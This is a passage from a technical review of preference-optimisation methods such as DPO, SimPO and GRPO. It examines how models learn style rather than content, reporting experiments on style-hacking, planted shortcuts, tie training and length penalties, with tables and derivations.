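Training adjusts the matrix $W$, the vector $c$ and the thresholds $\tau_i$. With a threshold of 0.2, a value of 0.5 strengthens the feature by 0.3, a value of −0.5 weakens it by 0.3, and a value of 0.1 leaves it unchanged. The actual version also prevents a feature's total activation from going below zero. On average, the adapter changed 95 features per token in the 2B model and 58 in the 9B model.

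The researchers trained the adapter on UltraFeedback and used a language model to sort the features by their text descriptions. "Style" covered formatting, punctuation and document structure, while "alignment" covered concepts such as ethics, honesty and safety. Style features rose from 19% to about 50% of active features in the 2B model, a relative increase of 155%. In the 9B model, they rose from 12% to about 42%, an increase of 256%. The share of alignment features fell by 44% in the 2B model and 54% in the 9B model.

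To find out which changes lowered the loss, Ferrao and colleagues switched off the adapter's steering for one category at a time. They also trained new adapters that couldn't steer style features at all:

| Condition | Loss, 2B | Loss, 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| Full adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Alignment steering off | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Style steering off | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Both off | 5.45 | 4.10 |
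| New adapter without style features | 3.90 | 2.62 |

In the 2B model, switching off style steering undid 58% of the improvement in the loss, while switching off alignment steering undid 1%. The gap was much smaller in the 9B model, at 21% and 6%. Ferrao and colleagues conclude that the model uses presentation as a proxy for quality, which they call "style-hacking".

They support this by dividing each increase in loss by the number of features in the category. By that measure, a style feature mattered 37 times as much as an alignment feature in the 2B model and nearly 6 times as much in the 9B model, although their sensitivity analysis gives 4.8 for the 9B model. But some features are much more active than others. On three benchmarks, style features accounted for about half of the total feature activation in the 2B model before training, and 16% to 21% in the 9B model. Those shares are close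 to the share of the improvement that depended on style steering, which was 58% in the 2B model and 21% in the 9B model. So the adapter may have relied on style features roughly as much as the model already did.

A larger problem is that the instructions for sorting features excluded content such as factual knowledge, scientific facts and mathematics from the "alignment" category. A feature that helps the model give the right cause of the Moon's phases would therefore belong to neither category. The 9B model kept 55% of its improvement with both kinds of steering off, and some of that could have come from content.

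It could also have come from style features that the sorting missed. When one of the researchers checked 300 features of the 9B model by hand, the automatic labels had found only 23 of the 67 style features. The sensitivity analysis allows for features wrongly included in a category but not for ones left out. The missed features also make the last row of the table harder to interpret. The new 9B adapter achieved 96% of the original improvement in loss without the labelled style features, but it may still have used many unlabelled ones.

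The training labels may have rewarded style too, because they came from ArmoRM, the reward model that scored bold text higher in 98% of Zhang and colleagues' matched pairs.

### What does the damaged adapter reveal about DPO?

The adapters also ruined the models' answers, even though the loss had improved greatly. Accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems fell from 53% to 7% for the 2B model and from 76% to zero for the 9B model. Their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval fell from 8.5% to 1.0% and from 34.7% to 0.2%, respectively. Published samples from the 2B model contain words run together without spaces, stray asterisks and fragments of other languages.

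The 9B adapter reached a lower loss than a 9B model fully fine-tuned with SimPO, which scored 78% on GSM8K. The two must have lowered the loss in different ways, so the features the adapter used may not be the ones a working model uses. An earlier version of the 2B adapter reached nearly the same loss as the final one, 2.60, but kept 44% accuracy on GSM8K. It used a different autoencoder without feature descriptions, so the researchers couldn't tell whether it also relied on style.

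Ferrao and colleagues suspect that the adapter pushed style features to extremes because SimPO has no KL penalty. But DPO can also keep widening the margin, so using DPO might not have prevented the collapse. Repeating the experiment with DPO would show whether the collapse still happens.

The adapters trained without style features did somewhat better. Their AlpacaEval win rates were 2.9% for the 2B model and 5.6% for the 9B model, still far below those of the untrained models. TruthfulQA scores rose from 56.1 to 60.1 for the 2B model and from 62.1 to 62.8 for the 9B model. GSM8K accuracy recovered to 19% for the 9B model but fell further, to 2%, for the 2B model.

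The 9B result is better evidence that steering style features caused some of the damage, because the new 9B adapter's loss barely rose. The new 2B adapter ended with a much higher loss, so its answers may have improved only because it had learned less from the preferences. The researchers also didn't try removing an equally active set of other features, so the recovery may not be specific to style.

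Removing these features did not remove style from the answers either. The adapter trained without style features could no longer use many formatting features, but it still learned to write in a more ornate tone. When asked how US states got their names, the original 2B model called their origins a "fascinating blend" of influences, while the adapter began its answer with "The genesis of American state appellations reflects a tapestry".

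## When does DPO improve content as well as style?

Geng and colleagues' gains on GSM8K are evidence that DPO can teach more than style. A model that learned only style shouldn't solve more maths problems than before, except perhaps by formatting its answers so that a checking program can read them more easily. But two different models wrote the responses in Geng and colleagues' pairs. A better test uses pairs in which one model wrote both responses and the preferred response is the one with the correct final answer.

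### Pairs that differ in correctness

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues ran this test with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025). The model wrote several solutions to each maths problem, and a program checked the answers against a reference. In each pair, the chosen response was a random correct solution and the rejected response was a random incorrect one. DPO on these pairs raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 47.4% to 53.7%. Correct solutions may still be tidier than incorrect ones, and some of the gain could come from stating answers in a form that the program can parse. But the same model wrote both responses, so the label can't be predicted from who wrote them.

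*Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) varied correctness more systematically. Nemotron 4B, a small reasoning model, wrote solutions to 3,500 maths problems, and the researchers used them to build four datasets, one for each combination of correct and incorrect preferred and rejected solutions. They then trained the larger Nemotron 8B on each dataset. Before training, Nemotron 8B averaged about 71.1% on maths benchmarks. Preferring correct solutions to incorrect ones gave the best result, 73.0%, and preferring one incorrect solution to another gave the worst, 71.9%.

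Training the model to prefer incorrect solutions to correct ones also improved it, by at least 0.8 points, so part of the gain can't come from learning that correct solutions are better. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning rather than in the final answer. That doesn't explain the gain from the reversed pairs, because solutions with wrong answers usually contain worse reasoning too. A simpler explanation is that they kept the best-performing checkpoint from each run, which tends to raise every score a little. If so, correctness accounts for roughly the one point that separates the best dataset from the worst. The effect is much smaller than for Llama, but Nemotron 8B already solved 91% of MATH-500 and had less room to improve.

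### Better reasoning from weaker models

The same researchers tested delta learning on reasoning problems. The chosen responses came from s1-7B and the rejected ones from s1-3B, both weaker at maths than Nemotron 8B, the model being trained. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses made Nemotron 8B worse, but DPO on the pairs improved it about as much as DPO on program-checked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a far stronger model.

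Lee and colleagues then kept the rejected responses from s1-3B and took the chosen responses from progressively stronger models. Although the training data contained only maths, maths scores hardly changed, while scores on science questions and on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, rose steadily. Better formatting is an unlikely explanation for the programming gains, because the code has to run.

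A language model rated each solution from 1 to 5 on five qualities to help identify what the stronger writers added. When s1-7B wrote the chosen solutions, they scored on average 0.96 points higher than s1-3B's for whether each step follows from the last, and 0.53 points higher for freedom from digression and repetition. When the 49-billion-parameter Nemotron wrote them, the leads were 2.08 and 1.34. All five leads were larger with Nemotron, so this comparison can't show which qualities helped. Freedom from digression is arguably style, and a model that rambles less may also finish more programs before it reaches its length limit.

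Training on the 5,000 pairs in which the chosen response most outscored the rejected one on a given quality worked about as well as training on all 16,500. Choosing pairs by how well the steps followed from each other was the most reliable method. But 87% of the top 1,000 pairs by that measure were also among the top 1,000 for overall strategy, so the judge may not have been rating two separate qualities. Showing that the selection mattered would also require a comparison with random subsets of the same size, since many DPO runs get most of their benefit early.

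A larger model in the same family isn't always a better teacher. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) checked preference labels based on model size against known answers. In most pairs, both responses were wrong. In the reasoning pairs where exactly one was right, the larger model had written the right one only about 66% of the time. Training Qwen3 8B on responses from two sizes of a model trained to search for information lowered its score by 1.3 points on MuSiQue, a test of questions that require several facts.

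### Do planted shortcuts displace the skill?

Shuieh and colleagues planted shortcuts in training data for three tasks: school maths, questions about a passage, and writing under constraints. In one maths dataset, for example, the correct solutions contained particular words such as "number" and the incorrect ones didn't. In one passage dataset, every affected chosen response was "no answer". The shortcut was present in either 10% or 90% of the pairs. They trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters using SFT, DPO and Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from responses marked individually as good or bad. The table gives the average accuracy of the three models at 10% and then at 90%:

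| Task and shortcut | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: particular words | 55% → 57% | 78% → 78% | 80% → 81% |
| Maths: answers only from 1 to 5 | 54% → 64% | 79% → 78% | 80% → 75% |
| Passage: particular words | 47% → 47% | 31% → 31% | 31% → 31% |
| Passage: a date | 40% → 42% | 31% → 30% | 30% → 32% |
| Passage: evidence late in the text | 44% → 32% | 31% → 30% | 30% → 29% |
| Passage: "no answer" | 47% → 11% | 31% → 28% | 31% → 20% |
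| Constraints: three-word vocabulary | 39% → 33% | 40% → 37% | 38% → 40% |

On two other constraint tasks, SFT and KTO scored close to zero, and DPO did only slightly better.

According to the paper's summary, preference methods do well in maths, while SFT does better on tasks that depend on a long context. This fits the scores in most rows but is a poor guide to robustness. When the shortcut became common, DPO's accuracy never fell by more than 3 points, whereas SFT's fell by 36 points on the "no answer" data, where it evidently learned to give that reply to everything. The paper also suggests that preference methods are more vulnerable to surface cues in passage questions, but its figures don't support that for DPO.

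DPO's scores may have been stable because it barely changed the models. Its scores on the four passage datasets at 10% were all between 30% and 32%, although the datasets taught different things. DPO ran for one pass through the data at a low learning rate, while SFT ran for three passes at a rate nearly seven times as high. Without the scores of the untrained models, we can't tell whether DPO ignored shortcuts or learned very little. The high maths scores could likewise reflect what the Llama models could already do, with SFT making them worse.

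### Why the chosen responses matter more

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive the policy that minimises the DPO loss without assuming that labellers follow the Bradley–Terry model. Let $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ be the distributions from which the chosen and rejected responses come. If the two responses in a pair are independent and the policy is unrestricted, then

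$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The formula treats content and style alike. Suppose 90% of chosen responses are correct, compared with 60% of rejected ones. The odds are 9 for chosen responses and 1.5 for rejected ones, so with β = 1 training multiplies the policy's odds of a correct answer by 6. If 80% of chosen responses have bullets, compared with 40% of rejected ones, and bullets are unrelated to correctness, training also multiplies the odds of bullets by 6. Neither gain reduces the other.

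The formula is also symmetric in the chosen and rejected responses. Raising the share of correct chosen responses to 95% would increase the factor from 6 to about 13, and so would lowering the share of correct rejected responses to 40%. Pan and colleagues argue that the chosen responses matter more, because rejected distributions that differ only where good responses are rare can lead to similar policies. This argument is plausible but depends on the data, so most of the support for their claim comes from their experiments.

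They gave each UltraFeedback prompt five responses, ranked by a reward model from "best" to "worst", and used different combinations to train Tülu 3 8B SFT:

| Chosen / rejected | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 76.8 | 46.8 | 12.7 |
| Low / worst | 79.3 | 56.1 | 25.8 |
| High / worst | 79.5 | 61.3 | 30.9 |
| Best / worst | 80.4 | 62.2 | 36.5 |
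| Best / high | 79.0 | 58.7 | 33.6 |

Improving the chosen responses from low to best quality added nearly 11 points on AlpacaEval, while worsening the rejected ones from high to worst added 3. On TruthfulQA the gains were 6 and 3.5 points. On GSM8K, a maths test, they were 1.1 and 1.4, so improving the chosen responses had no advantage there. The difference is largest on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares whole answers and style can affect the result most. The reward model that ranked the responses may also have scored them partly on style.

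A cleaner comparison kept the chosen responses identical and changed only the rejected ones. Widening the reward gap between them from 1.3 to 4.5 raised the AlpacaEval score from 28.4 to 29.2 and changed the GSM8K score by at most half a point. Once the rejected response is clearly worse, making it even worse apparently adds little, which agrees with the levelling-off that Geng and colleagues found.

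In an extreme case, the chosen responses are fixed and the current policy writes the rejected ones. The gradient of the log-probability, averaged over a policy's own responses, is zero, because raising some probabilities must lower others. So while the pairs' weights are all close to one half, the rejected responses contribute almost nothing to the average gradient, and DPO is close to SFT on the chosen responses with a KL penalty. In the experiments, this version of DPO scored 79.7 on GSM8K and 58.0 on TruthfulQA, while continued SFT scored 79.5 and 57.1.

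In delta learning, however, DPO can improve a model even with chosen responses that would harm it under SFT. This works because a weaker model writes the rejected responses, so their gradients don't average out, and they move the policy away from the weaker model's behavior. DPO can therefore improve content when the chosen responses are good, or when they are consistently better than bad rejected ones.

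### Is a separate reward model better at judging content?

Lin and colleagues (2024) and others observed that DPO's implicit reward ranks unfamiliar responses less accurately than a separate reward model does. To look for the cause, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained both on the same data, with the same loss and starting model. The only difference was that the separate reward model scored the hidden embedding of the finished response, while DPO's implicit reward came from the log-ratio.

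To see why this matters, suppose the chosen response is the single token "Yes", the rejected one is "No", and training can change the tokens' vectors but not the hidden embeddings. The margin depends only on the scores of "Yes" and "No", so training updates only those two vectors. The implicit rewards of "Agreed" and "Disagree" stay equal, so the policy can't rank them better than chance. A reward model can do better if the embedding of "Agreed" resembles that of "Yes", because raising the score of one then raises the score of the other.

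With longer responses, the implicit reward can be less accurate than chance. In one experiment, the prompts were questions about whether the model agreed with a statement. The chosen responses expressed agreement and the rejected ones disagreement. The implicit reward and a separate reward model both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the reward model was still right every time, but the implicit reward was right only 2% of the time. Making one phrase more likely takes probability from other phrases that could appear in the same place, including those with the same meaning.

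The theory of fixed features leaves out this difference between DPO and reward models, which concerns phrasing, a part of style. But there were only four chosen and four rejected responses, all written by hand, so the training data did little to make the policy learn more than wording. On UltraFeedback, with six models of up to 8 billion parameters, separate reward models were again usually better on held-out responses and on paraphrased or translated ones. When the test moved from chat to maths or code, DPO's implicit reward did as well or better, so it had evidently learned something that applied to unfamiliar subjects.

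A model can also rank correct answers higher without being able to write them. Razin and colleagues trained a small model to recognise a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. Its implicit reward ranked the valid route higher in 99% of test pairs, slightly more often than a separate reward model did, yet the model never produced a valid route. This is possible because the implicit reward is based on a log-ratio. With β = 0.1, a policy can give correct answers a lead of 1 in implicit reward while raising their probability by a factor of at most $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If that probability started at one in a trillion, the model will still almost never write a correct answer. High reward accuracy on content therefore doesn't show that the model's answers have improved.

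### Fresh responses or a different loss?

Early comparisons tended to favour PPO over DPO. According to Pan and colleagues, Xu and colleagues found in 2024 that a mismatch between the training data and the model's own responses hurts DPO more than PPO, and Ivison and colleagues were among those who found that year that DPO is more sensitive to data quality. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) attributes the gap partly to exploration, since DPO can't learn from good responses missing from its dataset. These comparisons changed the loss, the reward model and the supply of new responses all at once.

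Lanchantin and colleagues separated the loss from the supply of responses. They ran DPO on responses that the starting model had written in advance, and also with new responses from the model as it trained. They compared both with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes several responses to a prompt and training favours those that score above the group's average. All methods used the same answer checker for maths and the same reward model for chat, where GPT-4o judged the results:

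| Method | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| DPO, responses written in advance | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, writer updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, writer updated every step | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

The maths training problems come from NuminaMath, and Arena-Hard is another set of chat prompts with a judge. DPO with fresh responses did about as well as GRPO, and both did much better than DPO on responses written in advance. In this experiment, whether the responses were fresh mattered more than the choice of loss. Fresh responses still need a reward model or checker to label them.

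The pre-written responses were on-policy when training began and only became stale as the model changed, so the table doesn't measure how much using other models' responses hurts performance. The online runs may also have had another advantage, because in some runs the researchers updated the reference policy along with the model. This lets the model drift further from its starting point than a fixed reference would.

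Pan and colleagues found that adding 10% on-policy data to off-policy pairs with good chosen responses raised GSM8K from 80.8 to 82.2 and AlpacaEval from 34.5 to 39.4, but lowered TruthfulQA from 58.6 to 56.7. With poorer chosen responses, the gains on GSM8K and AlpacaEval were at most about half as large. Kim and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds for refreshing the data, because good responses appear more often in the policy's samples as it improves, and the training signal for them grows stronger.

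Fresh data may also avoid a problem that *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes. In maths the correct solution is always preferred, so DPO keeps lowering the probability of the incorrect one, even though the two may share many steps. A shared opening is unaffected because identical tokens cancel in the margin, but similar steps after the solutions diverge can still lose probability. In Lanchantin and colleagues' maths runs, the chosen responses didn't lose much probability, and adding an SFT loss to protect them brought no benefit.

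### Conditions for gains in content

The same model, loss and supply of fresh responses can make content better or worse, depending on the labels. Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with online DPO on maths, on chat, or on both:

| Training data | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 |
| Maths | 58.7 | 36.2 |
| Chat | 35.0 | 62.8 |
| Maths, then chat | 33.3 | 78.8 |
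| Chat, then maths | 54.7 | 71.9 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 65.6 |

Training on the chat data, which a reward model had labelled, nearly doubled the model's AlpacaEval score but lowered its maths score by 12 points. When chat training followed maths training, the model ended up worse at maths than before either, yet it had the highest AlpacaEval score in the table and would look like the best of the six models on that score alone. Mixing the two kinds of data kept nearly all the maths gain, so a model can learn to score well with a judge without losing content if some of the labels still reward content.

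The clearest gains have therefore come where a checker labelled the answers or where the writer of the chosen answers reasoned reliably better than the writer of the rejected ones. The model also needs to produce the better answer some of the time. Pairs of its own correct and incorrect solutions guarantee this, since a problem it never solves yields no pair. The network-route experiment shows what can happen when this condition isn't met. Fresh responses increased the gains but weren't necessary for them.

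Most of this evidence is about maths. The evidence for code is a higher score on one benchmark after maths training. The evidence for factual accuracy comes mainly from TruthfulQA, where more cautious answers could raise the score without adding to the model's knowledge. None of these experiments matched the chosen and rejected responses for length, layout and tone, so they show that content can improve, but not how much of any gain would remain if style were equal.

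## Which changes to the data or the loss reduce reliance on style?

Pairs that match in content but differ in style, which Moya and colleagues call ties, are useful for training as well as for experiments. In tie training, developers add ties to the ordinary preference data and randomly label one response in each tie as chosen. A tie could pair the bulleted Moon answer with a paragraph made of the same sentences. The DPO loss stays the same, and developers don't have to list the spurious features in advance, as long as the responses in some ties differ in those features.

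### Why would random labels help?

Suppose the policy already gives the bulleted answer an implicit reward 1 higher than the paragraph's. If the coin favours the bullets, the pair has a margin of 1 and a weight of 0.27, so training widens the gap a little. If the coin favours the paragraph, the margin is −1 and the weight is 0.73, so training pushes back much harder. On average, the preference for bullets shrinks. *Selective Tie Learning* averages the loss over the two labels:

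$$\ell_{\text{tie}}(m) = -\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big], \qquad \frac{d\ell_{\text{tie}}}{dm} = \tfrac12\tanh\!\left(\frac{m}{2}\right)$$

$m$ is the bulleted version's lead. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when $m$ is zero. Its slope is 0.23 when $m$ is 1 and 0.38 when $m$ is 2, and never reaches one half. In a log-linear policy, the gradient for the spurious coefficients is this slope times β times the difference in spurious features. The gradient for the causal coefficients is zero because the two responses have the same content.

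Moya and colleagues prove that ties shrink the spurious coefficients if margins are small and a further stability condition holds. In the simplest case, the spurious features are uncorrelated and vary equally. The remaining fraction of the spurious coefficients is then at most

$$\frac{\alpha\lambda_0}{\alpha\lambda_0 + (1-\alpha)\sigma^2}$$

where α is the share of ordinary pairs, and λ₀ and σ² are the average squared differences in each spurious feature in ordinary pairs and in ties. If the squared differences are five times as large in the ties, a dataset with 10% ties keeps at most 64% of the spurious coefficients, and one with 25% keeps at most 38%.

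The effect on content is easier to see in the earlier example of a policy that recognises the correct answer in 80% of pairs, where the correct answer is also the more formatted one 80% of the time. This table gives the best coefficients, multiplied by β, after adding ties that differ only in formatting:

| Share of ties | Formatting difference in each tie | Content | Formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
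| None | – | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 25% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| 25% | 2 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The content coefficient rises because the policy has to explain the same labels with less help from formatting.

Ties can also remove a useful clue. Suppose the policy could identify the correct answer from content in only 60% of pairs, while formatting identified it in 80%. With enough ties, the policy would rely on content instead of formatting, and on data like the training data it would favour the correct answer 60% of the time rather than 80%. Developers would accept that loss only if they expected formatting to stop predicting quality.

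### The hotel experiment

Moya and colleagues tested tie training on a language model by having Llama 3.2 1B Instruct recommend one of two invented hotels. Price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better. Details such as the building's age, the size of the lobby and the number of employees were irrelevant, but in the training data they tracked quality. The ties were pairs of hotels with nearly equal quality and very different irrelevant details. The researchers then tested the model on hotels whose irrelevant details tracked quality as before, had no relation to it, or pointed the wrong way:

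| Training data | Same correlation | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| Ordinary pairs and ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

The model with ties scored higher when the correlation was reversed than when it was absent. This can happen even if the model still relied on irrelevant details, because details that run almost exactly opposite to quality can narrow every margin without changing its sign, whereas random details will make the model get some close comparisons wrong. The 82.9% score without the correlation is therefore probably the better guide to how much reliance remained, and it is nearly 10 points below the score with the original correlation.

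Adding ties also meant training on more pairs, but the extra data alone doesn't explain the gain. A control run with the same number of ties and much less contrast in the irrelevant details had 77% accuracy on reversed correlations.

The small neural network from the data-scaling experiment also improved when ties made up a quarter of its data. Its accuracy on reversed correlations rose from about 25% to about 70%, but only when the dataset was large. The network was still more accurate when the spurious features favoured the better item than when they favoured the worse one, though the gap shrank from about 70 percentage points to about 45.

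In both experiments, the researchers knew each item's true quality, so they could tell which pairs were nearly tied. With real answers, annotators have to judge this, and if they can't tell the correct explanation of the Moon's phases from the one about the Earth's shadow, they may call the two a tie. Random labels would then push the policy to be indifferent between them, penalising a preference for accuracy just as they penalise a preference for bullets. Moya and colleagues say that near-ties work about as well as exact ones, but building ties systematically at scale remains an open problem. They also haven't tested the method on natural preference data.

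### Choosing the most useful ties

A tie whose two responses already have the same implicit reward has a slope of zero and teaches the policy nothing. *Selective Tie Learning* therefore asks which ties reduce spurious reliance most. For a log-linear policy, it measures reliance by the average squared contribution of spurious features to the margin, before scaling by β:

$$E(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde\theta_s^\top\Delta\phi_s)^2\big]$$

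It then calculates how much $E$ would fall if a given tie had slightly more weight in training. This depends on the strength of the tie's push, $\tanh(m/2)$, and on whether the push still opposes the current reliance after the other coefficients have adjusted. If it doesn't, the tie can increase reliance. In the log-linear experiments, the predicted effects of single ties had a relative error of 4.2% and the correct sign 99.8% of the time.

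These predictions take a lot of computation for a language model because they need a gradient for every tie and an estimate of the loss's curvature. A simpler rule is to keep the ties with the largest absolute margins, which requires only the log-probabilities from the policy and the reference policy. The researchers prove that this is the best rule based on margins alone if the ties' spurious differences follow a normal distribution with the same pattern of variation as in the ordinary pairs. A tie's expected benefit is then proportional to $m\tanh(m/2)$, where $m$ is its margin, so a tie with a margin of 2 should help about 12 times as much as one with a margin of 0.5.

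The procedure starts with DPO on ordinary pairs. The resulting model scores a pool of candidate ties, and training then starts again from the original model with the ordinary pairs and the selected ties. The researchers tried this on a version of the hotel task and on pairs of safe and unsafe answers with added emojis. The safe answer was always the preferred one, and it usually had more emojis in training and fewer in the test. These are the accuracies of Llama 3.2 1B Instruct with 500 ties and reversed correlations:

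| Selection of ties | Hotels | Emojis |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 74.6% | 59.3% |
| Largest absolute margins | 92.1% | 68.4% |

On hotels, 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones, while on emojis it took 500. The emoji result was much closer than the hotel result to the 50% expected from guessing, so emojis still misled the model in many pairs. The rule that takes less compute roughly matched the other on hotels and beat it on emojis.

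The rule can be applied without knowing which features are spurious, but the researchers needed to know this to build the pool. They made each tie by copying the winning response and either replacing the irrelevant hotel details or deleting the emojis, which left the content intact.

Selecting ties by margin could be harmful if some pairs are wrongly labelled as ties. Such a pair may have a large margin because one response contains a factual error that the policy has learned to recognise. With a margin of 2, it would be more likely to enter the training set than a genuine tie with a margin of 0.5, and its gradient with respect to the margin would be about three times as large. Developers would need to check the content of the ties with the largest margins most carefully.

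### Reversing pairs that differ only in style

*Style-Debiased DPO* finds ties in the preference data instead of constructing them. It is meant for teaching a model new facts. Developers first train the model on documents that contain the facts, then run DPO with a reference answer as the chosen response and the model's own answer as the rejected one. Many of the model's answers are already correct, but ordinary DPO makes them less likely merely because their length or wording differs from the reference.

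In the new method, a judge model, gpt-5-mini, scores how far each rejected response agrees with the facts. If $p$ is the share of pairs in which the rejected response is factually wrong, the loss for a pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = \begin{cases} -\log\sigma(m_\theta) & \text{if the rejected response is wrong} \\[4pt] -\dfrac{p}{1-p}\log\sigma(-m_\theta) & \text{if it is correct} \end{cases}$$

The minus sign before the margin in the lower line reverses the preference. Suppose there are five pairs, two with a factual difference and three that differ only in style. Then $p$ is 2/5, and the weight is (2/5)/(3/5) = 2/3. Suppose also that every pair pushes the policy by one unit towards the chosen responses' style, and that a factual pair also pushes it by one unit towards the right fact. The table compares the first training step under four treatments of the style-only pairs:

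| Treatment of the three style-only pairs | Push towards chosen style | Push towards facts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 |
| Leave them out | 2 | 2 |
| Random labels | 2 on average | 2 |
| Reverse them with weight 2/3 | 2 − 3 × 2/3 = 0 | 2 |

Random labels make the ties neutral, but the other two pairs still have a bias that later training has to shrink. Reversal cancels that bias from the start.

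The cancellation works only if style differs in the same way in every pair. If the style difference were twice as large in the two factual pairs, they would contribute 4 units and the reversed pairs would remove only 2. The assumption is plausible when all the chosen responses follow one template and one model writes all the rejected ones. It's much less plausible for a typical chat dataset, where the chosen response is longer in some pairs and shorter in others. Even in these experiments, the lengths of the rejected responses varied widely.

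The balance also holds only at the first step. Suppose training has raised the facts' contribution to the margin to 2 in the factual pairs. Their weight would then be 0.12, while the reversed pairs, whose responses agree on the facts, would still have a weight of 0.50 before the factor of 2/3. Overall, training would push the policy towards the rejected responses' style until style contributed −1 to every margin. A policy that started with no stylistic bias would therefore acquire one in the opposite direction.

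### Did the model recall more facts?

For QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, the researchers trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on synthetic documents about 265 articles. It then had to answer 4,609 questions from memory. About a third of the rejected responses in the preference data were wrong, which gives a weight of about one half. All the methods in the table used the same pairs and the same learning rate:

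| Preference training | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint | Words per answer at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.2% | – | 28 |
| Standard DPO | 56.0% | 54.6% | 15 |
| SamPO, which corrects for length | 57.3% | 57.3% | 2 |
| Style-debiased DPO | 59.2% | 58.0% | 382 |

Standard DPO did even worse with the learning rate from the original DPO paper, scoring 52.8% at best. Removing the pairs whose rejected responses were correct brought standard DPO back to about the starting score, but not clearly above it.

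The evidence that reversal helps is weaker than the table suggests. Averaged over three training runs, style-debiased DPO scored 58.6% at the checkpoint that did best on the test questions, but only 56.8% at the final checkpoint, which is lower than SamPO's single run. To isolate the effect of reversal, the researchers compare the full method's 59.2% with 55.8% for a version without reversed pairs. But that version was trained at twice the learning rate, and at that rate the full method reached only 56.6%.

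The results on AToKE, a benchmark of facts that change over time, are much stronger. It might ask which team a footballer played for in one period and which team he joined later. The table gives average accuracy on questions about old and new facts:

| Model | Rejected responses that were wrong | Before DPO | Standard DPO | Style-debiased DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15% | 88.5% | 73.8% | 98.2% |
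| Qwen3 8B | 13% | 84.4% | 48.5% | 89.0% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 73% | 68.4% | 67.3% | 91.6% |

Standard DPO did the most damage where correct rejected responses were most common, as the explanation predicts. The explanation accounts less well for standard DPO's failure to help Gemma, whose rejected responses were mostly wrong. Style-debiased DPO also has a penalty that stops the correct rejected responses from becoming less likely than under the reference policy. Standard DPO had no such penalty, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of cancelling style. Each AToKE result comes from a single run.

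The method also changed the models' style. On AToKE, the Llama model's average answer grew from 6 words to 272. Most answers were still short, but 18% had more than 1,000 words, usually because the model repeated one or two sentences. This happened even though the researchers had already excluded the end marker from the log-probabilities, because the reversed pairs had trained the model not to stop in early runs. Answers also grew longer on QuALITY, which fits the drift towards the rejected responses' style, since those responses were 2 to 3.5 times as long as the chosen ones.

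Some of that style may have been useful. Before choosing an option on QuALITY, the model often recalled parts of the story, and the recalled passage typically contained the answer to questions that only this model answered correctly. Reversal may therefore have raised accuracy partly by teaching the model to write out what it remembered. Comparing it with a model prompted to do the same would help test this.

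### When one correction strengthens another bias

Stylistic features tend to occur together, so discouraging one can lead a model to rely more on another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) names this effect and applies the idea to both explicit reward models and DPO's implicit rewards.

In DPO, preventing the policy from using one spurious feature could make it rely more on another. Suppose the longer response wins 70% of pairs, the response with more bullets wins 70%, and the longer response has more bullets in 80%. Suppose also that the policy can use only these two features, and that each wins half the pairs where they disagree. The best coefficients, after multiplying by β, are then 0.55 for each feature. If the policy can't use length, the coefficient for bullets rises to 0.85.

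Whether correcting for length makes the policy rely more on bullets depends on the kind of correction. R-DPO's length term can account for length's effect on the labels without becoming part of the policy. If that term had the right size, 0.55, the coefficient for bullets would stay at 0.55. Tied pairs whose responses differ only in length would have the same weakness as removing length from the policy, because the policy would use bullets to recover some of the lost information. Tied pairs in which length and bullets vary independently would penalise reliance on both.

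The experiment in *Reward Bias Substitution* used GRPO instead of DPO. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with a reward model and subtracted a penalty for every 100 tokens, with four runs at each setting:

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |
| Average confidence that the model states | 0.80 | 0.84 |
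| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, and neither did measured sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. Training without the penalty hadn't changed factual accuracy or confidence, so the penalty caused the changes in both.

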